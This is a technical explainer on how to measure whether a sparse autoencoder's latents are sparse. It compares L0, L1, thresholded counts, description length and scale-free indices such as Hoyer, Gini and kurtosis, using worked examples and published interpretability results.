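# How to measure whether a sparse autoencoder's latents are sparse

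## What a sparse autoencoder is and what it means for it to be sparse

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can examine. At every token of text (a word or a piece of a word), each layer of the language model produces an activation vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The autoencoder takes one such vector and rewrites it as a weighted sum of a few items, called latents, from a dictionary that may hold thousands or millions of them. "Sparse" means that on any one input, almost all latents should have a weight of exactly zero. Researchers can check this by counting, but there are several things to count, and an autoencoder can look sparse by one measure and not by another.

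### Why researchers decompose activations

A neuron is a single coordinate of an activation vector. Many neurons are poor units for interpreting a network because they are polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

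The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in small artificial networks but did not settle how far it extends to real ones. A feature is a concept or direction that the studied network represents, while a latent is a unit of the autoencoder that at best matches a feature. Many papers use "feature" for both, but *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) keeps the terms separate. The distinction is useful here because every measure of sparsity describes latents.

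Packing many features into few dimensions works only if the features are rarely active. Suppose two features with non-negative values a and b share one dimension, pointing in opposite directions, so that the network stores the number a − b. When only one feature is active, the sign shows which one it is. A ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, then recovers both values: ReLU(a − b) gives a, and ReLU(b − a) gives b. When both are active, they partly cancel and the readout is wrong. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) review this two-feature case in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. As the features get rarer, the ReLU readout approaches perfect recovery, while every linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

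A sparse autoencoder is meant to do the same recovery on a real network, where nobody knows the features beforehand. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's example, the activation for the token "Canada" might be a sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". A good autoencoder would activate a handful of latents for these directions and leave the rest of the dictionary at zero.

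Some researchers no longer accept this premise. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for the polysemantic neurons of an early vision model. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. If they are right, researchers need sparse autoencoders less than they had assumed, but the problem of how to count active latents is unchanged.

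### Encoder, decoder and loss

Let x be an activation vector with D numbers, and let F be the dictionary width, the number of latents. The encoder computes one score per latent, its pre-activation, and passes the scores through an activation function σ that produces the zeros:

$$z = W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}, \qquad f(x) = \sigma(z)$$

The decoder then rebuilds the vector from the latents that are not zero:

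$$\hat{x} = b_{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the activation of latent i, and $d_i$ is its decoder direction, a column of the matrix $W_{dec}$. F is normally much larger than D. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons.

Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

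The first part is the reconstruction error. S penalizes non-sparse solutions, and the coefficient λ sets the weight of that penalty. For a fixed dictionary width and training method, using fewer latents typically makes the reconstruction less accurate.

For that reason a sparsity figure means little without a figure for reconstruction next to it. (An autoencoder that outputs zero for every latent is as sparse as can be.) The common choice is explained variance, the share of the variation in the inputs that the reconstruction reproduces:

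$$EV = 1 - \frac{\text{mean of } \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\text{mean of } \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average input. Always answering with the average scores 0, and a perfect copy scores 1. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, report the fraction itself, as a normalized error.

### Four ways of producing zeros

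Designs differ mainly in σ and S. This affects measurement because it determines whether L0, the number of non-zero latents on an input, is chosen in advance or results from training.

*ReLU with an L1 penalty* is the original method, used by Bricken and colleagues. The ReLU sets every negative score to zero. The penalty S is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute activation values, and minimizing it tends to push scores below zero on most inputs. The experimenter chooses λ, trains the autoencoder, and then measures L0. The penalty uses L1 because L0 provides no gradient to train on, but L1 also shrinks the activations of the latents that remain active.

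*TopK* drops the penalty. On each input it keeps the k largest scores and zeroes the others, so the experimenter sets L0 in advance, to the same value for every input. Gao and colleagues add a ReLU as a safeguard. It zeroes any negative scores among the k, so k is strictly a maximum, but for reasonable choices of k the k largest scores are almost always positive.

*BatchTopK* selects latents over a whole batch. From n inputs, it keeps the n × k largest scores, so L0 averages k across the batch but can differ between inputs. In one such autoencoder, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the number of active latents per input ranged from one to more than 80. After training, they replace the batch selection with one global threshold, which they estimate by averaging the smallest score kept in each batch. The average L0 may then differ from k, especially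 on text unlike the training data.

*JumpReLU* gives each latent its own learned threshold θ. A score above θ passes unchanged, and anything else becomes zero. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) train it with a penalty on L0 itself. L0 is a count, so it changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. They therefore substitute an artificial gradient for scores close to the threshold. The experimenter again controls L0 only indirectly, by adjusting λ.

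To compare the four, suppose an autoencoder with four latents produces the scores (2.1, 0.3, −0.5, 0.9) on input A and (0.2, −1.0, 0.1, 0.4) on input B.

| Activation function | Active on A | Active on B | Status of L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3 | 3 | outcome of training |
| TopK, k = 2 | 2 | 2 | set in advance, per input |
| BatchTopK, k = 2 | 3 | 1 | set in advance, on average |
| JumpReLU, all θ = 0.35 | 2 | 1 | outcome of training |

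An L0 of 32 from a TopK autoencoder with k = 32 is just the chosen setting, so we learn nothing about the language model from it. An L0 from a ReLU or JumpReLU autoencoder is only slightly more informative, because experimenters tend to adjust the penalty coefficient λ until L0 reaches the value they want. Bussmann and colleagues, for example, chose the coefficients for their JumpReLU baselines to match L0 values of 16, 32 and 64. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, contrast this with classical compressed sensing, in which the sparsity level is an unknown property of the process that generated the data. In interpretability, they write, it is typically a design choice that balances readability against reconstruction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, however, hold that there is a correct value.

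### The activation matrix

The activation matrix contains the activation value of each of a trained autoencoder's F latents on each of N inputs, with one row per input and one column per latent. Every sparsity measure discussed so far summarises this matrix.

The L0 of a row is the number of non-zero entries in it, and the L1 is the sum of their absolute values. Mean L0 is the average L0 over all rows. The firing frequency of a column's latent is the fraction of inputs on which that latent is non-zero. Many papers call this density, so a low density means a sparse latent.

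Three labels pick out columns with extreme frequencies, and the cut-offs are conventions:

- A dead latent never fires on a stated number of inputs. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used a sample of ten million tokens, Gao and colleagues followed them, and *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) still uses a window of ten million activations. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data, counts latents that never fire on its evaluation set.
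- A dense latent fires on a large share of inputs. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, draw the line at a firing frequency of 0.1, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues also single out latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens.
- An always-on latent fires on all or nearly all inputs. Usage is loose here. *ContextBench* (2025) discards latents above 2% so as to avoid "always-on" cases, although a latent at 3% is silent on 97 inputs out of 100.

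Whether a latent counts as dead can depend on the stated number of inputs. A latent that fires on average once in twenty million tokens has about a 60% chance of not firing in a sample of ten million, in which case it would be counted as dead even though it is only rare.

Here is a made-up matrix with four inputs and six latents:

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 | Latent 5 | Latent 6 | L0 | L1 |
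|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Input 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Input 3 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Input 4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Firing frequency | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | | |

Mean L0 is (2 + 2 + 1 + 3) / 4 = 2, and mean L1 is 9.2 / 4 = 2.3. Latent 1 fires on all four inputs. Latents 2 and 6 never fire, but four inputs are too few to establish that they are dead. The 10% convention isn't useful with so few inputs, because a latent that fires once already has a firing rate of 25%. Input 4 has the most active latents but nearly the smallest L1, so L0 and L1 can rank inputs differently.

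### One identity

Rows and columns describe the same non-zero entries, and this ties the measures together. Let K be the number of non-zero entries in the whole matrix. Adding up L0 over the rows gives K, so mean L0 is K / N. Counting down the columns also gives K, and each column's count is N times that latent's firing frequency $p_i$, so the frequencies add up to K / N as well. The non-zero share of the matrix is K / (N × F). Therefore

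$$\text{mean } L0 \;=\; \sum_{i=1}^{F} p_i \;=\; F \times (\text{non-zero share})$$

In the example, K is 8. The frequencies add up to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 2, and 6 × 8/24 is also 2.

The identity holds for any autoencoder and any data, so we can use it to calculate the average firing frequency from a reported mean L0 and width. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from the AI company Anthropic. All three had a mean L0 below 300 and explained at least 65% of the variance. Dividing mean L0 by width gives an average firing frequency below 0.03% for the smallest dictionary and below 0.0009% for the largest. About 65% of the largest dictionary's latents were dead, so the live ones fired on average on fewer than 26 tokens in a million.

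If the dictionary doubles in size and L0 stays the same, the share of non-zero activations halves, even though no input uses fewer latents. This is one reason to distrust a tall peak at zero in a histogram of all activation values as evidence of sparsity.

Mean L0 also limits how many dense latents there can be. Each latent that fires on more than 10% of inputs adds more than 0.1 to mean L0, and a latent that always fires adds 1. If mean L0 is 50, fewer than 500 latents can fire on more than 10% of inputs, however wide the dictionary is.

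### What "the latents are sparse" can mean

Calling latents "sparse" can mean three things. It can mean that few latents are active on any one input, which is a property of the rows of the activation matrix that neuroscientists call population sparseness. It can also mean that each latent is active on few inputs, which is a property of the columns that they call lifetime sparseness. People also sometimes mean that activity is spread across the dictionary, with most latents in use and few dead.

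By the identity, the row claim and the column claim cannot come apart on average: mean L0 divided by F is the average firing frequency. They come apart in how the non-zero entries are distributed. Keep the size of the example, four inputs by six latents with eight non-zero entries, and rearrange:

- Latents 1 and 2 fire on every input and the others never do. Each row has an L0 of exactly 2, but no latent is selective, and two thirds of the dictionary is dead.
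- Input 1 activates all six latents, input 2 activates two of them, and inputs 3 and 4 activate none. No latent fires on more than half of the inputs and none is dead, yet one row is completely full.
- Every input activates two latents, and all six take turns, two of them firing twice and four firing once. On this toy scale, all three claims hold.

Mean L0 is 2 in each case, and the non-zero share is one third. Telling the cases apart takes the spread of L0 over inputs and the list of firing frequencies, neither of which can be worked out from the mean. (Biologists often judge lifetime sparseness by the shape of a neuron's response distribution instead of a count, and then even the averages need not agree.)

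None of the three claims implies that the latents mean anything. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single, easily measured number that would show whether an autoencoder was working, but found none satisfactory. They found firing frequencies extremely useful as a guide, but they also read examples by hand, checked the reconstruction error, and tested the method on toy models with known answers. Gao and colleagues describe a limiting case that shows sparse latents need not mean anything. An infinitely wide autoencoder with k = 1 can have latents spread densely through the whole activation space, so that every input has a latent that reproduces it perfectly. L0 is then 1, explained variance is 100%, and each latent can be as rare as one likes, but the dictionary contains no structure.

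## What L0, L1 and other sparsity formulas measure

The L1 of an input equals its L0 multiplied by the average activation of its active latents, so a low L1 can come from few active latents or from many weak ones. L0 counts the active latents and ignores how strongly they activate. Several other formulas fall between the two. They differ mainly in how much weight they give to weak activations, and this difference can reverse a sparsity ranking.

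### When L1 and L0 disagree

A code is one row of the activation matrix. In one example, code A, a single latent has an activation of 10. In another, code B, fifty latents each have an activation of 0.1. All other activations in both codes are zero.

| | L0 | L1 |
|---|---|---|
| Code A: one latent at 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Code B: fifty latents at 0.1 | 50 | 5 |

B is twice as sparse as A by L1, but interpreting B requires looking up fifty latents, compared with one for A.

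The same reversal turns up in trained autoencoders. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal notes from the company's interpretability team, lists results for L1-trained autoencoders with 131,072 latents on small language models. One, trained on the neurons of a one-layer model, had an L0 of 99.6 and an L1 of 17.2. Another, trained on the residual stream of a four-layer model (the running vector that each layer reads and adds to), had an L0 of 33.2 and an L1 of 19.1. The second activated a third as many latents on average but had the larger L1. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the activations come from different places and L1 depends on how the team normalized them. L0 avoids this problem because it is a count and has no units.

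Within one site, L0 and L1 moved together but at different rates. On the one-layer model, raising the penalty coefficient λ from 2 to 10 cut L0 by a factor of five, from 99.6 to 20.1. L1 fell only by a factor of 2.4, from 17.2 to 7.1, because the average activation of an active latent doubled. Using L1 alone would therefore underestimate how much sparser the codes became.

### The scaling loophole

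L1 can also fall when nothing about the code has changed. Divide every activation by ten and multiply every decoder direction by ten:

$$\sum_i \frac{f_i}{10}\,(10\,d_i) \;=\; \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Dividing every latent's activation by ten and multiplying the decoder's weights by ten leaves the reconstruction and the set of active latents unchanged. L0 therefore stays the same, but L1 falls to a tenth of its former value. A ReLU encoder can shrink its activations this way by dividing its weights and biases by ten. Training can repeat this rescaling, so it can bring the L1 penalty arbitrarily close to zero without making the latents any sparser.

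*Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows that other penalties have the same loophole as L1. Without a penalty, the code that best reconstructs an input usually has few values at or near zero. Shrinking that code and enlarging the decoder to match pushes any smooth penalty with its minimum at zero towards that minimum. Using a deeper, nonlinear decoder generally doesn't prevent this.

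The usual remedy is to fix the length of every decoder direction at 1. Bricken and colleagues did this, and *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) follows them and gives the loophole as the reason. Weight decay also works, because it adds a penalty on the squared size of the weights, which discourages a larger decoder. TopK avoids the problem because it doesn't penalize the size of activations. Lu and colleagues remark that fixing the lengths or choosing k merely replaces one setting with another, and that TopK also forces simple and complicated inputs to use the same number of latents.

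Anthropic took a different route in 2024. The team let the decoder directions have any length and multiplied each activation by that length in the penalty:

$$\lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert_2$$

If an activation shrinks tenfold and its decoder direction grows tenfold, the product of the activation and the direction's length stays the same, so the rescaling doesn't reduce a penalty on that product. The team believed that penalizing this product was the most important change to its training method since *Towards Monosemanticity*. After training, the team multiplies each latent's encoder weights and bias by the length of its decoder direction and divides the direction by the same number. The reconstructions stay the same, and each decoder direction has unit length.

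An L1 computed after that step is comparable between two autoencoders trained on the same activations, but it still has the units of those activations and would double if the language model's vectors were twice as long. The team therefore also rescales each dataset so that the average vector length is the square root of the number of dimensions, which lets the same λ mean the same thing on models of different sizes.

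### Shrinkage

Even with the loophole closed, an L1 penalty distorts the activations it acts on. The simplest case has one latent with a unit-length decoder direction, and an input that lies along that direction with length x. Training looks for the activation f ≥ 0 that minimizes

$$(x - f)^2 + \lambda f$$

The derivative with respect to f is −2(x − f) + λ. Setting it to zero gives

$$f = x - \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

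as long as x is greater than λ/2. For anything smaller, the best choice is f = 0. (Some papers put a factor of ½ in front of the reconstruction error, and the shift is then λ.)

With λ = 1, inputs of length 10, 0.6 and 0.4 get activations of 9.5, 0.1 and 0. The L1 penalty is meant to produce zeros, but it also reduces every other activation, a side effect called shrinkage. The reduction is the same size for each, so weak activations lose a larger fraction of their value. If the active decoder directions are at right angles to one another, each active latent loses λ/2, so L1 is too low by L0 × λ/2. Real decoder directions overlap, so this is only a rough guide.

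On Pythia 70M, a small open language model, Chaudhry and colleagues found that the plain L1 penalty reduced the magnitude by up to about 25% at an L0 of roughly 22. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that shrinkage gets worse as λ rises, and that scaling the activations back up afterwards does not fully repair the damage. They suggest that the penalty may also have led training to poorer encoder and decoder directions. Their gated autoencoder uses one computation to determine which latents are active and another to determine how strongly, and applies the L1 penalty only to the first. It reconstructed vectors at close to their true size and needed about half as many active latents for comparable fidelity.

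### Why L1 is still in the loss

L1 is convenient for training because its slope is 1 at every positive activation, so gradient descent pushes weak activations down as hard as strong ones and can bring them to zero. L0 has a slope of zero at every positive activation, so it doesn't push them down at all. *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) points out that exhaustive search is the only sure way to find the sparsest solution by L0.

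Some theory also supports substituting L1 for L0. L1 is the tightest convex approximation to L0, and in many classical problems minimizing it picks out the same non-zero entries as minimizing L0 would. Those results assume that the dictionary is fixed and that the inactive entries are not too correlated with the active ones. Chaudhry and colleagues argue that the wide dictionaries used on language models necessarily violate the second condition. An autoencoder also has to learn its dictionary at the same time. *Research Report: Alternative sparsity methods for sparse autoencoders with OthelloGPT*, an online post about a small model of the board game Othello, reports finding no proof that L1 is a sound choice for that harder problem.

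L1 is in the loss mainly because it is practical, which is not a reason to report it as evidence of sparsity. Once an autoencoder is trained, it no longer needs a gradient, and anyone can count its active latents directly. Rajamanoharan and colleagues train with L1 and evaluate with L0.

### Weak activations and thresholds

L0 counts an activation of 0.001 the same as one of 10. Suppose code C combines the two earlier codes, with one latent at 10 and fifty at 0.1. Its L0 is 51, but if the decoder directions are orthogonal unit vectors, the latent at 10 contributes 99.5% of the reconstruction's squared length, excluding the decoder bias.

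In some cases, Anthropic's team trained for twice as long with half as many latents, and L0 fell by 30% while reconstruction error and L1 changed by less than 1%. The average activation of active latents must therefore have risen by about 40%. The most likely explanation is that many active latents in the original runs were only weakly active, although the team's notes don't include the distribution of activations that would confirm this. The team concluded that comparing runs by L0 requires care.

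Counting nonzero activations also requires inactive latents to be exactly zero. ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU all produce exact zeros, but not all designs do. For example, the "leaky" version of TopK in *Research Report* reduces the activations outside the top k to small values above zero. Researchers then count the activations above some threshold ε, and the result can depend heavily on ε. For code C, the count is 51 when ε is 0.05 and 1 when ε is 0.2.

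The choice of threshold matters less when there is a gap between weak and strong activations. Lu and colleagues plotted the activations of two autoencoders trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. With a penalty on the logarithm of the activations, the values fell into two well-separated groups, so any threshold between them would give the same count. With an L1 penalty, there was no clear division.

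The Othello experiments show how using different thresholds can make results impossible to compare. *Research Report* gives the share of activations above 1.0 for one training method (32.6%), above 0.01 for another (3.8%) and above zero for two more (25.7% and 12.1%). According to a footnote, different thresholds seemed more informative for different methods, but readers can't rank the four methods by sparsity from these figures.

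It is sensible to report the count at several thresholds spread over a few orders of magnitude. If the count barely changes, the choice of threshold doesn't matter. If it falls steadily as the threshold rises, no single value should be called the L0. The decoder should also be normalized first, because with a threshold, shrinking the latents and enlarging the decoder can again lower the count without changing the reconstruction. For example, dividing code C by ten and enlarging the decoder to match lowers the fifty weak latents to 0.01, so a threshold of 0.05 excludes them.

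Lu and colleagues set the threshold from the data, placing it where the activations on each side vary least among themselves. This removes one subjective decision, but it produces a cut-off even when there is no gap in the activations.

Their results also show that the number of active latents depends on whether one counts before or after averaging. They generated data from three separate four-dimensional subspaces and trained a TopK autoencoder with k = 4, so no input could activate more than four latents. For each subspace, they averaged every latent's absolute activation over many inputs and then counted the active latents in the average. The counts were 10, 10 and 7, because different inputs from the same subspace activated different latents and the average included all of them. This is a reasonable way to measure how many latents a whole subspace occupies, but it differs from mean L0,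 which counts the active latents for each input and then averages those counts.

### Comparing L0 across dictionary widths

An L0 of 64 is less impressive in a dictionary of 1,048,576 latents than in one of 16,384. The larger dictionary has many more specialized latents, so each input should need fewer of them. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) proposes comparing the two in bits.

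They treat an autoencoder as a way of sending activation vectors to a friend. The sender transmits the decoder once, and its cost becomes negligible over a large dataset. For each input the sender then transmits which latents are active and how strongly. Picking out one latent among F takes log₂ F bits. If each activation value takes another B bits, the description length of the input is at most about

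$$L0 \times (B + \log_2 F)$$

Naming 64 latents out of 16,384 takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits. Naming 64 out of 1,048,576 takes 64 × 20 = 1,280 bits, or 43% more for the same L0. To get back to 896 bits, the larger dictionary would have to bring L0 down to about 45. (These are upper bounds. The latents can go in any order, which saves 296 bits in each case and leaves about 600 and 984, but the difference of 384 bits stays the same.)

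For example, Ayonrinde and colleagues consider a published autoencoder for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65. At 7 bits per activation, the autoencoder's codes take 1,405 bits per token, while sending the model's 768 activation values directly at the same precision takes 5,376 bits.

At the other extreme, they imagine a dictionary with a separate latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, so that L0 is always 1. They give its description length as 13,993 bits, which appears to be a mistake. Identifying the sequence takes 1,999 bits, and they multiplied this by 7 where their formula adds 7, so the correct figure is about 2,006. The autoencoder still has the shortest description, but by a much smaller margin. They acknowledge that it is also the only one of the three that loses information, since it explains 93% of the variance.

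An experiment on MNIST provides more persuasive evidence. It compared the description lengths of autoencoders of different widths, all trained to the same reconstruction error. Narrow dictionaries with a high L0 learned small fragments of digits. Very wide dictionaries with a low L0 learned something close to whole digits, much like a memorized copy of the dataset. The dictionaries in between gave the shortest descriptions, and their latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. Choosing the lowest L0 would have selected the memorized digits, a milder version of the infinitely wide dictionary with k = 1 that Gao and colleagues described.

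Adding a latent can also lower L0 while increasing description length. Suppose two features, P and Q, are each present on 10% of inputs, independently of each other. An autoencoder with one latent for each has a mean L0 of 0.20. If it instead had three latents, for P alone, Q alone, and both together, at most one would be active at a time, and mean L0 would fall to 0.19. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that splitting of this kind always lowers L0. They measure description length here by entropy, the average number of bits an ideal code needs to report whether each latent is active. This split raises it slightly, from 0.938 bits to 0.954. If P and Q instead occurred together on 9% of inputs, the split would lower both measures, L0 from 0.20 to 0.11 and description length from 0.938 bits to 0.598.

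L0 and description length differ in the same way for hierarchies. A latent for "bird" and another for "any other animal" never need to be active together, which keeps L0 low. Latents for "animal" and "bird" have a higher L0 because both are active for every bird, but they give a shorter description because the sender mentions "bird" only when "animal" is active.

Description length has its own drawbacks. It requires a choice of how precisely to record the activations, which Ayonrinde and colleagues make by rounding them more and more coarsely until the reconstruction suffers. Using the measure to choose an autoencoder also requires training a set of them to the same error. Dead latents increase the description length in the simple formula, because F includes them, but not in the entropy version, so it would be fairer to use the number of live latents in the simple formula. A short description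 is not necessarily one that people can understand, so Ayonrinde and colleagues also require that a person can understand each latent without considering the others.

### Measures that ignore overall scale

Four other measures compare activations with one another, so multiplying every activation by the same number doesn't change the result. Three of these measures use the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared activations.

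The Hoyer measure comes from Hoyer (2004), in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*. It is based on the ratio of L1 to L2:

$$\text{Hoyer} = \frac{\sqrt{F} - L1/L2}{\sqrt{F} - 1}$$

It equals 1 when a single latent is active and 0 when all F latents are equally active.

The Treves-Rolls index, named after two neuroscientists, divides the square of the average activation by the average of the squared activations:

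$$\text{Treves-Rolls} = \frac{\left(\frac{1}{F}\sum_i f_i\right)^2}{\frac{1}{F}\sum_i f_i^2} = \frac{(L1/L2)^2}{F}$$

Lower values of this measure mean sparser codes. It contains the same ratio as the Hoyer measure, so for dictionaries of equal width, both measures always rank codes in the same order of sparsity.

The Gini index is better known as a measure of income inequality. Sort the activations from smallest to largest and write $f_{(k)}$ for the k-th. Then

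$$\text{Gini} = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{F} \frac{f_{(k)}}{L1}\cdot\frac{F - k + \frac{1}{2}}{F}$$

Equal activations give 0, and the index approaches 1 as a single latent takes everything.

Kurtosis measures how far a distribution is dominated by extreme values. Taken around zero, it is

$$\text{Kurtosis} = \frac{F\sum_i f_i^4}{\left(\sum_i f_i^2\right)^2}$$

When statisticians compute kurtosis, they usually subtract the mean from every value first, and often subtract 3 from the final result. Neuroscientists have applied kurtosis to the responses of neurons.

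The three example codes score as follows for a dictionary of 16,384 latents. The last column shows how many equally strong latents would give the same score as code C.

| Measure | A: one at 10 | B: fifty at 0.1 | C: both together | Equal latents matching C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 1 | 50 | 51 | 51 |
| Gini | 0.9999 | 0.9969 | 0.9989 | 18 |
| Hoyer | 1.000 | 0.952 | 0.996 | 2.2 |
| Treves-Rolls | 0.00006 | 0.00305 | 0.00014 | 2.2 |
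| Kurtosis | 16,384 | 328 | 16,221 | 1.0 |

Unlike L1, all of these measures rank A as sparser than B, but they differ widely on C. L0 counts C's fifty weak latents in full, and the Gini index counts them as about a third of that number. Kurtosis gives them almost no weight, because raising activations to the fourth power makes the strongest one far outweigh the rest.

### Hurley and Rickard's six criteria

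Hurley and Rickard consider a list of numbers sparse when a few entries hold most of the total. To find the best formula for measuring this, they tested fifteen against six properties they thought a measure of sparsity should have. They took four of the properties from economists' work on inequality and two from earlier work on signals.

| Criterion | Change to the list | What should happen to sparsity |
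|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | move part of a larger entry to a smaller one, without reversing their order | falls |
| Scaling | multiply every entry by the same positive number | stays the same |
| Rising Tide | add the same positive amount to every entry | falls |
| Cloning | append a copy of the whole list | stays the same |
| Bill Gates | make an already very large entry larger | rises |
| Babies | append a zero | rises |

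Only the Gini index met all six. The results for the measures relevant here were:

| Measure | Robin Hood | Scaling | Rising Tide | Cloning | Bill Gates | Babies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| L0 with a threshold | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| L1 | no | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Kurtosis | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Hoyer | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
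| Gini | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Small examples are enough to show most of the failures. A Robin Hood transfer of 1 from the largest entry of (0, 1, 3, 5) to the second smallest gives (0, 2, 3, 4). Both lists have three non-zero entries and a sum of 9, so the transfer changes neither L0 nor L1.

Some of these results depend on details of the formulas. Hurley and Rickard leave the factor F out of kurtosis. With the factor restored, as in the formula above, kurtosis also meets Cloning and Babies, and fails only Robin Hood. For example, moving 0.01 from the middle entry of (0.3, 1, 2) to the smallest should make the list less sparse, but their version of kurtosis rises from 0.656 to 0.659. They did not test the Treves-Rolls index, which meets all six criteria if a lower index counts as sparser. It ranks lists of the same length in the same order as the Hoyer measure, and dividing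 by F makes it meet Cloning and Babies. The Gini index is therefore less unusual in meeting all six criteria than their table suggests.

In one of their numerical tests, they filled lists with zeros and ones and gradually raised the probability of a zero. Kurtosis hardly changed until the lists were almost entirely zeros, and then rose sharply. This is because their version of kurtosis equals 1/m when a list has m equal non-zero entries. Going from 90 non-zero entries to 50 raises it from 0.011 to 0.02, while going from two to one raises it from 0.5 to 1.

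I would not score autoencoders by all six criteria, because two of them are questionable here. The Babies criterion requires sparsity to rise when a zero is added to the list. In an autoencoder, that zero could be a dead latent, so a researcher could improve the score by padding the dictionary with latents that do nothing. L0 meets this criterion only because Hurley and Rickard count the zeros. Autoencoder researchers count the non-zero latents instead, so adding a dead latent leaves their L0 unchanged, which is surely better.

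The cloning criterion has a similar problem. Duplicating every latent in a code doubles the number of active latents a person has to read but leaves the Gini index unchanged. Hurley and Rickard call this criterion arguable for some applications. They add that when the number of entries is fixed, the Hoyer measure and the Gini index both meet all the remaining criteria.

### Using scale-free measures on autoencoders

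These measures need no threshold, are less sensitive to faint activations than L0, and don't depend on the units of the language model's activations. Unlike L0, they also have a useful gradient.

*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the Hoyer measure as a training penalty to avoid the shrinkage that comes with penalizing norms. The penalty applies to columns of the activation matrix, so it rewards each latent for being prominent on few inputs. Each latent also learns an offset, which is subtracted before the measure is computed. As a result, a latent that has the same non-zero value on almost every input can score as very sparse, even though L0 would count it as active on all of those inputs.

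There is little evidence that such penalties produce better latents. *Research Report* tested one that equals (L1/L2)² and scored each autoencoder by how many facts about the Othello board its latents could reliably identify. The best autoencoder with this penalty identified 21, compared with 29 for plain L1, 38 for a smoothed version of L0 and 45 for leaky TopK. But the search for good settings relied on guesswork, according to the post, and the results come from a single small model.

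Reporting scale-free scores has a serious drawback for wide dictionaries, where the scores all bunch up near the sparse end. Fifty equally active latents have a Hoyer measure of 0.33 in a dictionary of 100, 0.95 in one of 16,384 and 0.994 in one of 1,048,576. The Gini index of equally active latents is one minus their share of the dictionary, so it rises with width even when no input uses fewer latents.

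The ratio (L1/L2)², which is the Treves-Rolls index without the division by F, does not depend on the width. It can be read as an effective number of active latents, which is 1 for code A, 50 for code B and 2.2 for code C. Chaudhry and colleagues compute the same quantity from each latent's running average activation and call it effective sample size. Code C has an L0 of 51, so an effective number of 2.2 means that a couple of latents dominate and the rest are faint. Reporting only the 2.2 would hide the other 49 latents, which may or may not matter to the language model.

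Multiplying all activations by the same factor does not change these measures, but rescaling a single latent can. For example, if one latent's activation in code B is multiplied by 100 and its decoder direction is divided by 100, the reconstruction is the same and fifty latents are still active, but the effective number falls from 50 to 2.2. A unit-length decoder is therefore still necessary when the measure is applied to rows. The column version that Dooms and colleagues use does not have this weakness, because it compares each latent only with itself.

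The meaning of a sparsity score also depends on which numbers went into the formula. A high Gini index over the activations on one input means that a few latents dominate that input, as expected with sparsity by rows. Chaudhry and colleagues instead compute the index over the latents' firing frequencies. A high value then means that a few latents do most of the firing, and they treat lower values as better. On Pythia 70M, with L0 at about 128 for both, their autoencoder scored 0.670 and a TopK autoencoder scored 0.903. The most frequently firing 10% of latents accounted for 48% of all firing in their autoencoder and 86% in the TopK autoencoder.

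## Why a pooled histogram peaked at zero is weak evidence

A pooled histogram plots how often each value occurs in the activation matrix, combining all inputs and all latents without distinguishing rows from columns. For a sparse autoencoder, the plot typically has a tall bar at zero and a low tail to the right. A code in which every latent is active on every input can produce the same plot, so a concentration of values at or near zero is weak evidence that the latents are sparse.

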